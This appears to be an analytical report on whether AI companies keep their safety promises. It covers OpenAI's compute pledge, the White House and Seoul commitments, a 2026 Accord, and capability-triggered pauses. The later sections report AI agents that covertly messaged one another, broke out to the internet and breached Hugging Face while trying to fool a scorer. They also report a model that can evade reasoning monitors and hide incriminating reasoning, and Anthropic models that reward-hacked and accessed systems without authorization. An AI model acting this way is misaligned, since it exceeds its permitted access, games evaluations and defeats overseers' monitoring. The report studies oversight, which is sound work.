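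Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". As he left, he asked the remaining staff to act with the gravitas their work deserved (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. More safety researchers left that summer, and Fortune (2024) named eight, including Schulman.

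Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered that the company would put more weight on testing the models it was developing than on theories about future ones. There is a reasonable case for that choice. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes reported that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division to avoid isolating them. But he also thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get priority there.

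In July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman, and their first question was whether OpenAI planned to honour its 20% commitment (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would, NDTV reported, and Altman posted that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI said in its letter that the promise had never been for one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because it described the new team as the "chief basic research bet" and expected others to contribute. But the announcement was about superintelligence, and it described the new work as an addition to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work counted towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet at least part of its promise without doing any new research.

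The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep to the letter of its promise, though outsiders can't tell how close it is without an agreed way of counting. But Leike, Kahn and the senators could measure the company against the figure, which they could not do with the extinction statement. The figure also led to a second public promise, though none of this shows that the alignment researchers got any more chips.

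### Signers compared with non-signers

The dates on which companies first published a safety framework seem to favour the signers.

| Company | Signed the 2023 statement? | First safety framework | Months after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive | September 2023 | 4 |
| OpenAI | Chief executive | December 2023 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | Chief executive | May 2024 | 12 |
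| Microsoft | Two senior executives | February 2025 | 20 |
| Amazon | No top leader | February 2025 | 20 |
| Meta | No top leader | February 2025 | 20 |
| xAI | Two co-founders, but not Musk | February 2025 (draft) | 20 |

Companies whose chief executives signed took just under eight months on average, and the others took 20 months. Much of this gap seems to be a selection effect. In February 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, said "more hysterical". Their companies already differed in the expected direction long before the extinction statement. OpenAI had also let outside testers look for dangerous abilities in GPT-4 and published the results in March 2023, two months before the statement.

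A government deadline explains the later dates. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all seven companies agreed with governments to publish frameworks by February 2025, and four did so at the deadline. Microsoft is the most useful case because two of its most senior technical leaders had signed, yet it published in the same month as Meta and Amazon. Either a signature has little effect unless it is the chief executive's, or the deadline prompted Microsoft to publish when the signatures had not. xAI's date is weaker evidence because Musk announced the company only in July 2023.

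Employees' views may also explain part of the difference. By late July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* had 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, but only 62 from Meta, which has many times Anthropic's workforce. A company with many worried employees is more likely to have a chief executive who signs and to write a framework early, whether or not anyone circulates a statement.

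A missing signature is not a reliable sign of indifference either. Meyer noted that Musk did not sign the extinction statement, though he had warned about AI for years and had signed the pause letter that March. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers in 2026, a former OpenAI employee conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she called this her "speculative opinion". If she was right, xAI was less careful than OpenAI despite Musk's long public record of alarm.

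LeCun's choices show that wording affects who will sign a statement. The Asilomar text he signed says that catastrophic or existential risks need planning "commensurate with their expected impact". Someone who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can accept that. The 2023 sentence puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that LeCun was the only one of the three "godfathers" of deep learning who did not sign it. So the extinction statement separated people by belief, although it required nothing further of those who signed.

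### How executives talked about extinction afterwards

Altman became more optimistic after signing. Early in 2023 he had said that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". ControlAI compares this remark with his later prediction that AGI would change the world "much less than we think". In a November 2023 interview he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction, and the only harm it describes in any detail is disruption to jobs. Amodei also changed his emphasis. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about how much good AI could do, partly because he wanted to lose his reputation for predicting doom.

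By 2026, AI company leaders were voicing alarm again. Amodei published an essay in September, after that summer's breach at Hugging Face, and his rivals endorsed it. Musk, who had never stopped warning about AI, testified in April that AGI should be in the hands of people "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that SpaceX, which had recently bought xAI, was then preparing to sell shares to the public. May 2023 does not look like a turning point in any of these records. The tone softened as the companies raised money and sharpened again after the breach.

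### Public relations or sincere worry

Critics think the vagueness helped the signers. Meyer argued that the sentence also advertised the technology's power, and quoted the linguist Emily Bender's view that the real concern should be harms companies are already doing, "not abt Skynet". Critics have also charged that leaders hoped for regulation they could afford and smaller competitors could not. The Asilomar principles had drawn similar suspicions. Within weeks, Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, objected that the transparency clauses were much too narrow, which left the public to trust powerful people to interpret the rest. Blue and Hogan, in *Getting democracy wrong*, called for more critical scrutiny of the principles because so many of their signatories were wealthy and powerful.

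The case that the signers were sincere rests mostly on timing and on who did not join them. Altman gave his 2015 warning before OpenAI existed or had a product to promote. If talk of extinction were simply good marketing, the heads of Nvidia, Amazon and Meta should have joined in, since they were also selling AI, but they played the danger down. Critics reply that OpenAI and Anthropic had a particular use for such talk, because they recruited researchers by presenting themselves as the responsible builders of a dangerous technology. Defenders also argue that the signers could not have broken the statement, because it required nothing of them. On this view, the failure over the 20% counts against OpenAI because of the separate promise it made in July.

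The change in Altman's language helps a little in distinguishing the two readings. If he had used extinction to attract investors, he would probably have talked about it more as OpenAI's fundraising grew, but he talked about it less. That weakens the marketing theory, though it fits a milder version of the critics' case, in which he dropped an honest worry when it became awkward. Executives' positions on regulation would be stronger evidence, provided the rule in question would burden their own company more than its smaller rivals. Executives would accept such a rule if they were mainly afraid of extinction, but oppose it if they wanted protection from competitors.

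Private records are even better evidence of sincerity, because they are not written to impress the public. The 2026 trial produced some. Zilis's account of worries about an arms race supports the view that leaders were sincere in the early years, and Achiam's account of Musk suggests that sincere fear can lead to haste. The jury sided with OpenAI that May, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports, but a verdict on Musk's legal claims does not settle what anyone believed in 2023. The refusal of the Superalignment team's requests for extra chips is harder to reconcile with sincerity, because the team was so far below its promised share. Still, an executive who sincerely believed that OpenAI had to beat less careful rivals might also have refused the requests, and would act like a cynical one until those rivals verifiably slowed down.

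## How well companies keep promises made to governments

OpenAI made its 20% promise alone, but when a government negotiates a text with many companies, rivals have to agree on it. Some items in these texts are still concrete enough for an outsider to check.

The White House commitments of 2023 are the best studied of these texts. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments: to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated content, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. They said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The commitments stayed in place when the next administration rescinded President Biden's executive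 order on AI.

The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. Read literally, it did not apply to a company's next model if that model only matched GPT-4. In September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

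Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase quoted from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase describes, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. If both scorers gave 1s at about the rate found in the final scores, they would have agreed on half the pairs by chance, so the scoring depended a good deal on judgement.

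OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3% according to the conference paper's results section, but 52, 53 or 54% in the abstracts of the paper's different versions.

Anthropic's score shows how the points add up.

| Commitment | Anthropic's points | Average for all 16 companies |
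|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | 23% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 2 of 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 35% |
| Total | 24 of 30 (80%) | 53% |

Anthropic made no models that produce sound or images, so it received its four points for content marking by default. Without those indicators, it would have 20 of 26 points (77%), about the same as Google. Points given by default also raised the average for content marking to 92%, though the eight companies that did make such models still averaged 83.9%.

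Anthropic lost one point because its scaling policy described tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to model weights. One more sentence in the document might have earned the point without any change in security. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Anthropic had asked 1,000 Americans to help draft a set of principles for an AI system, but the scorers gave no credit for this because the participants were giving their views, not learning about the technology.

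Security of model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments on both of the figures that Wang and colleagues give for it. Their abstract puts the average at 17%, with eleven companies on zero, while their results section puts it at 22.9%. The whole difference is due to Palantir, a data-analysis company. The paper's introduction lists Palantir among the companies with no points, but its chart of the scores gives the company all three points. The sixteen companies have 11 of a possible 48 points if Palantir's are included, and 8 (16.7%) if they are not.

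### Precise promises and vague ones

If precise wording made companies more likely to keep a promise, the specific items should have scored higher than the vague ones. Wang and colleagues single out the four items on research into risks to society as exceptionally broad. The table compares those four with some of the more specific items.

| Promise | Wording | Companies credited, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
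| Report what the model can do | Specific | 16 |
| Advance AI safety research | Vague | 12 |
| Protect children | Vague | 11 |
| Advance privacy | Vague | 10 |
| Have outside experts red-team models | Specific | 8 |
| Publish safety evaluations | Specific | 5 |
| Set up bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws | Specific | 4 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Vague | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Specific | 1 or 2 |

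Specific promises scored no better than vague ones, and several scored much worse. Part of the reason is that a vague promise is easier to satisfy. The scorers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Scores for trust and safety teams were low because the scorers set a stricter test. A company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection did.

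Commercial interest seems to explain which promises companies keep better than the wording of the promises does. Every company reported what its models could do, which also serves as advertising. Far fewer published the results of safety tests, which may put customers off. But Wang and colleagues point out that the low score for bounties doesn't fit this explanation, since a company that pays outsiders to find flaws has good reason to tell them about the payments.

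Precision still helped the people checking. Whether Meta protects children is open to dispute, but anyone can check whether a company has published a bounty programme that covers its AI systems. Salesforce, for instance, claimed credit for its bounty programme, and the scorers refused the point because the company had not said that the programme covered AI. With a vaguer promise, they would have had no grounds to refuse. The White House text did not assign anyone to do this checking, and the first systematic scores came two years after the first signatures.

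### Conduct or disclosure

A company can score zero either because it did nothing or because it published too little about what it did. Adobe, for example, red-teams its image generator, Firefly, but got no point for it because it had not made clear which risks it tested for. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. They also have a good reason not to publish details of how they secure model weights, since those details would help a thief.

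The scores can also be too generous. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government body then responsible for testing models. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research in the same year it disbanded its Superalignment team. The study's rules excluded the team's complaints about computing power because they became public through the press.

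Asking the companies directly produced similar results. According to Wang and colleagues, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* contacted the first seven signers a year after they had signed, and six replied. She found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, public reporting or rewards for outside researchers. Anthropic has since published a page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. The page also shows how much these commitments overlap. Anthropic promised risk testing of its models in both the White House commitments and later international ones, so counting a company's promises can overstate how much it has agreed to do.

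Even if the scores measured conduct perfectly, they would not show that signing caused it, because Wang and colleagues scored no companies that had refused to sign and no company's conduct before July 2023. The first seven signers averaged 69.0%, and the group that signed two months later, in September, averaged 44.6%. Six of the first seven were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, signed on the same day but scored 36.7%, below the September group's average. Something other than signing early evidently set the six apart, such as their size, their money or the number of safety researchers they already employed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices suited the commitments better, and the study can't separate this selection effect from the effect of the commitments.

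The best evidence of an effect comes from new institutions. Four of the first signers founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they promised to establish or join such a body. Its technical reports are partly meant to help members comply with voluntary commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic later signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for testing, and they were the only two companies to get the point for sharing information with government. These steps took staff time and opened the companies' models to outsiders, though both had let outside groups test models before.

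### A deadline at Seoul

The next text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, included a deadline. Sixteen companies signed it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signers included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China, a much more international group than had signed the White House text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, setting out which risks it would treat as intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the intolerable level.

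The Seoul text required little new of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had published their frameworks by the end of that month. But the four companies that waited until the deadline, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI, differ in size, business model and attitude to extinction risk, and they probably would not all have acted in the same few weeks without the Seoul deadline. This is better evidence of an effect than anything in the White House scores, although it is only of the second grade, and each company chose its own thresholds.

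Other signers missed the deadline by at least ten months. In December 2025, METR, the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, listed twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them among the 20 that had signed at Seoul (60%). The other eight faced no penalty. The companies that published were mostly the better-known ones, with customers, journalists and governments watching them, so the deadline probably worked through reputation. A smaller company with less public attention risks less damage to its reputation by missing it.

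Wang and colleagues drew a different lesson from the White House text, which was that commitments should be tailored to what each company does. It makes little sense to ask a company that mostly doesn't develop models to protect model weights. The White House took this approach in 2024, when it negotiated commitments against sexual images made without consent and gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations to suit their platforms. The Seoul text handled the problem by letting each company write its own framework.

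### The White House Accord of 2026

The Trump administration produced its own text after a summer in which AI models broke into outside companies' systems. On 29 September 2026, the president and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company while Altman presented new products at its developer conference. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, are not among the six. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the Accord covers today's models as well as future systems.

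The document is about a page long, plus signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
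2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports.

The Accord sets no deadlines or penalties and names no one to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It isn't entirely clear whether the signers made promises or recommendations. The document urges developers to adopt four sets of best practices, several of which the six companies had already adopted (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). But Zuckerberg spoke of "principles and commitments" and said the companies had agreed to have their boards review auditors'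 reports (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*).

### The same test applied to the Accord

The method that Wang and colleagues used on the 2023 commitments also works on the Accord. Five of the Accord's six signers, all but xAI, were in the earlier study, so their scores at the end of 2024 give a rough idea of how much of its text was already normal practice.

| What companies should do | Can an outsider check it? | Nearest 2023 indicator | Signers credited with it, of five |
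|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor models' capabilities and alignment | Only from what the company publishes | Internal red-teaming | 5 |
| Ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Yes, once an incident becomes known | None | – |
| Empower an internal team to check the controls | Only from what the company publishes | Empower trust and safety teams | 1 |
| Have an independent outsider assess the controls | Partly, if the company names the outsider | External red-teaming | 5 |
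| Have an independent board committee oversee the work | Usually, at companies listed on a stock exchange | None | – |
| Meet regularly to set standards | Yes, if the companies announce the meetings | Join a forum on safety standards | 5 |

The promises only loosely match what the companies were doing before. For example, an auditor has to judge whether a company's defences work, which requires much more access than an outside red-teamer needs. Still, all five companies were already testing their models internally, bringing in outsiders and meeting in a forum almost two years before they signed.

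The clause about hacking is the most demanding because it specifies a result rather than a procedure. A company can have a monitoring team, an auditor and a committee and still fail it. Three of the signers would have failed it on the day they signed. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Deutscher notes that OpenAI already had a mechanism to keep its model off the web, but the model behind the Hugging Face breach got around it. Companies could argue over the word "unintended", since developers deliberately have models attack practice targets. But a confirmed break-in at a company that had nothing to do with the test would be hard to excuse on those grounds.

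Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the Accord's second layer as asking companies to "empower an internal team". The word "empower" had already caused trouble in 2023. Among the five signers in the earlier study, only Google had shown that it empowered its trust and safety team. A team that finds a problem also needs executives who will listen. Basu reports that on the day of the signing *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, OpenAI had people doing something like the job described in the second layer, but they lacked power. The Accord would address this only if the board committee heard the warnings directly and acted on them.

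How much the Accord adds to outside assessment depends on the signer. It specifies neither the auditor nor the auditor's access, so it offers less than the employee-level access that Amodei and Altman had promised outside evaluators earlier in September. The third layer could therefore change most at Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It would also mean more if the companies agreed on a common standard, so that an easy audit did not count as much as a hard one. Deutscher mentions one candidate, a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies.

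Outsiders will have trouble telling which of the six have acted since September. The auditors and internal teams report to the board, which can keep their findings private. A company could carry out most of the Accord without announcing it, so silence from a signer is no better evidence of inaction than a zero was in the 2023 scores. The board committees are the easiest part to observe, at least at Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company Alphabet, which all have shareholders to inform. But a new committee would not necessarily result from the Accord. OpenAI's board gave a safety committee independent oversight in 2024, two years before Brockman signed.

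The signers and the administration disagree about what should come next. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words, adding that it was something "the whole industry could come to". David Sacks, now advising Trump on AI, treated it as an achievement in itself, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility". The 2023 commitments were openly a stopgap until regulation arrived. The Accord allows only that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and Trump presented it as a reason for companies to police themselves. If legislators seek binding rules, companies may therefore cite the Accord as proof that they already have enough.

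## Capability thresholds that made companies stop work

Nobody can tell whether a company will keep an if-then commitment until one of its models becomes capable enough to trigger it. OpenAI reached that point in August 2026 with Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused part of the work on Astra and slowed its other frontier training. But another OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, so either that incident or the written commitment could have caused the slowdown.

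### How OpenAI's framework is meant to work

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause severe harm under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025): biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each category has a lower threshold, High, and an upper one, Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

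For cybersecurity, the commitment operates in five steps.

1. OpenAI defines the capability. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.
2. Staff test the model. The automated tests have scores, fixed in advance, that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. Experts can follow up with slower and more thorough tests.
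3. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can weigh other evidence, so a test score doesn't settle the question.
4. The same group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, both from malicious users and from a model that causes harm on its own.
5. OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and work stops or continues. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

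OpenAI had left the fourth step unfinished for Critical models because it had not written the standards their safeguards would have to meet. It promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them. Read literally, this promise could let development resume as soon as the standards were written, although a separate clause requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after its first warning about Astra, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

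The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI did not use this provision to keep working on Astra.

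### The breach that came first

In early July OpenAI was testing several models, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that when agents got stuck, they found a way to leave messages for one another in the service that supplied their software packages, although they were supposed to work alone. They also exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters.

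Most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating. They wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would also check their method, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate, found that most of those attacking Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool the scorer (Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*). OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July and disclosed its part in the breach two days later.

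The model mainly responsible was one OpenAI had built for internal research and never meant to release. Some safety experts thought it had already shown Critical capabilities, which should have triggered the halt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* asked OpenAI about this on 27 July and got no answer. The experts had a good case under the second part of the definition. The agents had devised and carried out a long attack using previously unknown flaws, and nobody had even given them the goal of attacking Hugging Face. But they started from login credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet, and people could disagree about whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target.

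OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that did the damage in the breach, which may have amounted to a halt for that model, but it never declared the model Critical. It later described Astra, which had no part in the breach, as the first model it had designated at that level.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. An agent left the first message on the message board on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know about the board or grasp its importance. An if-then commitment works only if someone connects such evidence to a threshold, and nobody at OpenAI did so in time. The company's monitors for models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached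 Hugging Face's systems.

### Astra from August to September

On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

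OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were still paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, though smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

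Monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the agents it covered. The estimate covers only inference, which means running a model rather than updating it, so monitoring used well below 20% of OpenAI's total computing power. Experts told Forlini's magazine that the computing power used to investigate the breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI did not estimate the cost of delaying its largest run, which could easily have been higher.

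OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI never stopped work because of the formal finding. It had paused earlier because it could not rule the finding out, although at that point the framework required it only to start preparing safeguards. By the time it confirmed the finding, it had written its own standards and judged that it met them.

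Its test results partly supported that judgement. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the July incident, Sol tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to, Astra could also sometimes evade the monitors that OpenAI had partly relied on when it decided that work could resume.

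### What the framework explains and what the breach explains

OpenAI's stoppages look like one event in most accounts, but their dates and stated purposes point to different causes.

| What OpenAI did | When | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Immediately after the incident | Breach |
| Halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment | After the incident, probably from late July | Breach |
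| Paused work on Astra that lacked the new controls | 7 August | Framework |
| Extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools | From 7 August | Framework |
| Held back the largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Delayed Astra's release | Until 3 September | Mostly the framework |

The two-week halt is the clearest case. In late July, about a week before the Astra finding, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI's September post says the two-week pause came after the incident and was meant to harden the training systems. Its August account of the breach also lists delayed training runs as part of the response. Yet on 18 August the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to reconcile with the other statements. OpenAI also had an incentive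 to say it, because a company looks better if it seems to be following a plan rather than reacting to an accident.

The evidence that the framework led to the measures on Astra is stronger. They came the day after the finding, they applied to a model that had played no part in the breach, and OpenAI cited the policy as the reason. But OpenAI was already responding to the breach. Earlier that week, an OpenAI engineer had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI would probably have applied some of the new controls to Astra anyway. The framework probably led it to act sooner, set a stricter standard for this one model and announce the measures publicly.

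Governments were watching closely, but there is no sign that any of them ordered the pause. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, the White House had sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft process for testing frontier models while Altman was in Washington to preview a new model. He thought the process was voluntary only in name. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to require a way to shut models down, and the European Union had just gained the power to inspect models and fine their makers (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. If federal testing was likely to hold up Astra anyway, OpenAI gave up less by delaying the release than it seemed to. But testing before release would not explain why the company also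 stopped internal research.

The influence of reputation and staff is harder to separate from that of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several senior safety staff had recently left, including the head of safety systems and Achiam, the chief futurist. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman defended the decision by writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety. Outsiders had already quoted the Critical definition against the company in July, and ignoring it a second time would have been embarrassing. If reputation did move OpenAI, the written threshold was part of the reason, because it gave critics an exact standard to cite.

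Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause was a good sign and a possible guide for later cases. In her view, pacing means that labs take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard. Roon, an anonymous commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wondered whether the employees' July letter deserved the credit, but asked companies to act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

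### Anthropic with and without a threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic's scaling policy led to stricter safeguards without an accident to prompt them. The company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its safety levels, because it was worried that the model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model was that capable. As Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains, the policy required stricter safeguards whenever the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic presented the decision as a precaution, but by its own summary of the rule, being unsure was enough to make the safeguards compulsory. OpenAI's framework had no such rule for halting work, so its first pause on Astra depended more on judgement.

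Because Anthropic had prepared, it did not have to stop work in 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the company began putting these protections in place even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. The safeguards included real-time classifiers that block help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. The weight files are so large that copying them at that speed would take a thief a long time, which gives staff a chance to notice.

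The written commitment best explains this case, because there was no incident and Anthropic applied a level of protection it had defined in advance. The models' growing abilities may also have contributed, since they would have worried a careful company anyway. OpenAI announced similar steps on biology in June 2025, but it also had a framework, so comparing the two doesn't show what either company would have done without one.

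The summer of 2026 is a better comparison, because Anthropic then stopped work that its policy did not require it to stop. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it then paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and shut down the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the time of the post, though some environments were still awaiting review.

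On 14 August, probably while some of that training was paused, Anthropic had published a 186-page report arguing that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed its safeguards. But it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). The company told Axios that it had wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, and did not mention a threshold (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). The incidents explain this pause, and they make it more likely that OpenAI would have halted training for two weeks even without a framework.

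Anthropic had also stopped work twice earlier that year without a public incident or a declared threshold. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after staff saw signs of reward hacking (scoring well by cheating instead of doing the task). In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments as faulty. That spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. The company made these expensive decisions on its own staff's judgement.

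But the public learned most of this months later and could not have held Anthropic to any of it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic's original promise to pause had at least offered predictability, but the company withdrew it in February, the same month it discarded the three days of training.

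## Why companies rewrote their promises to pause

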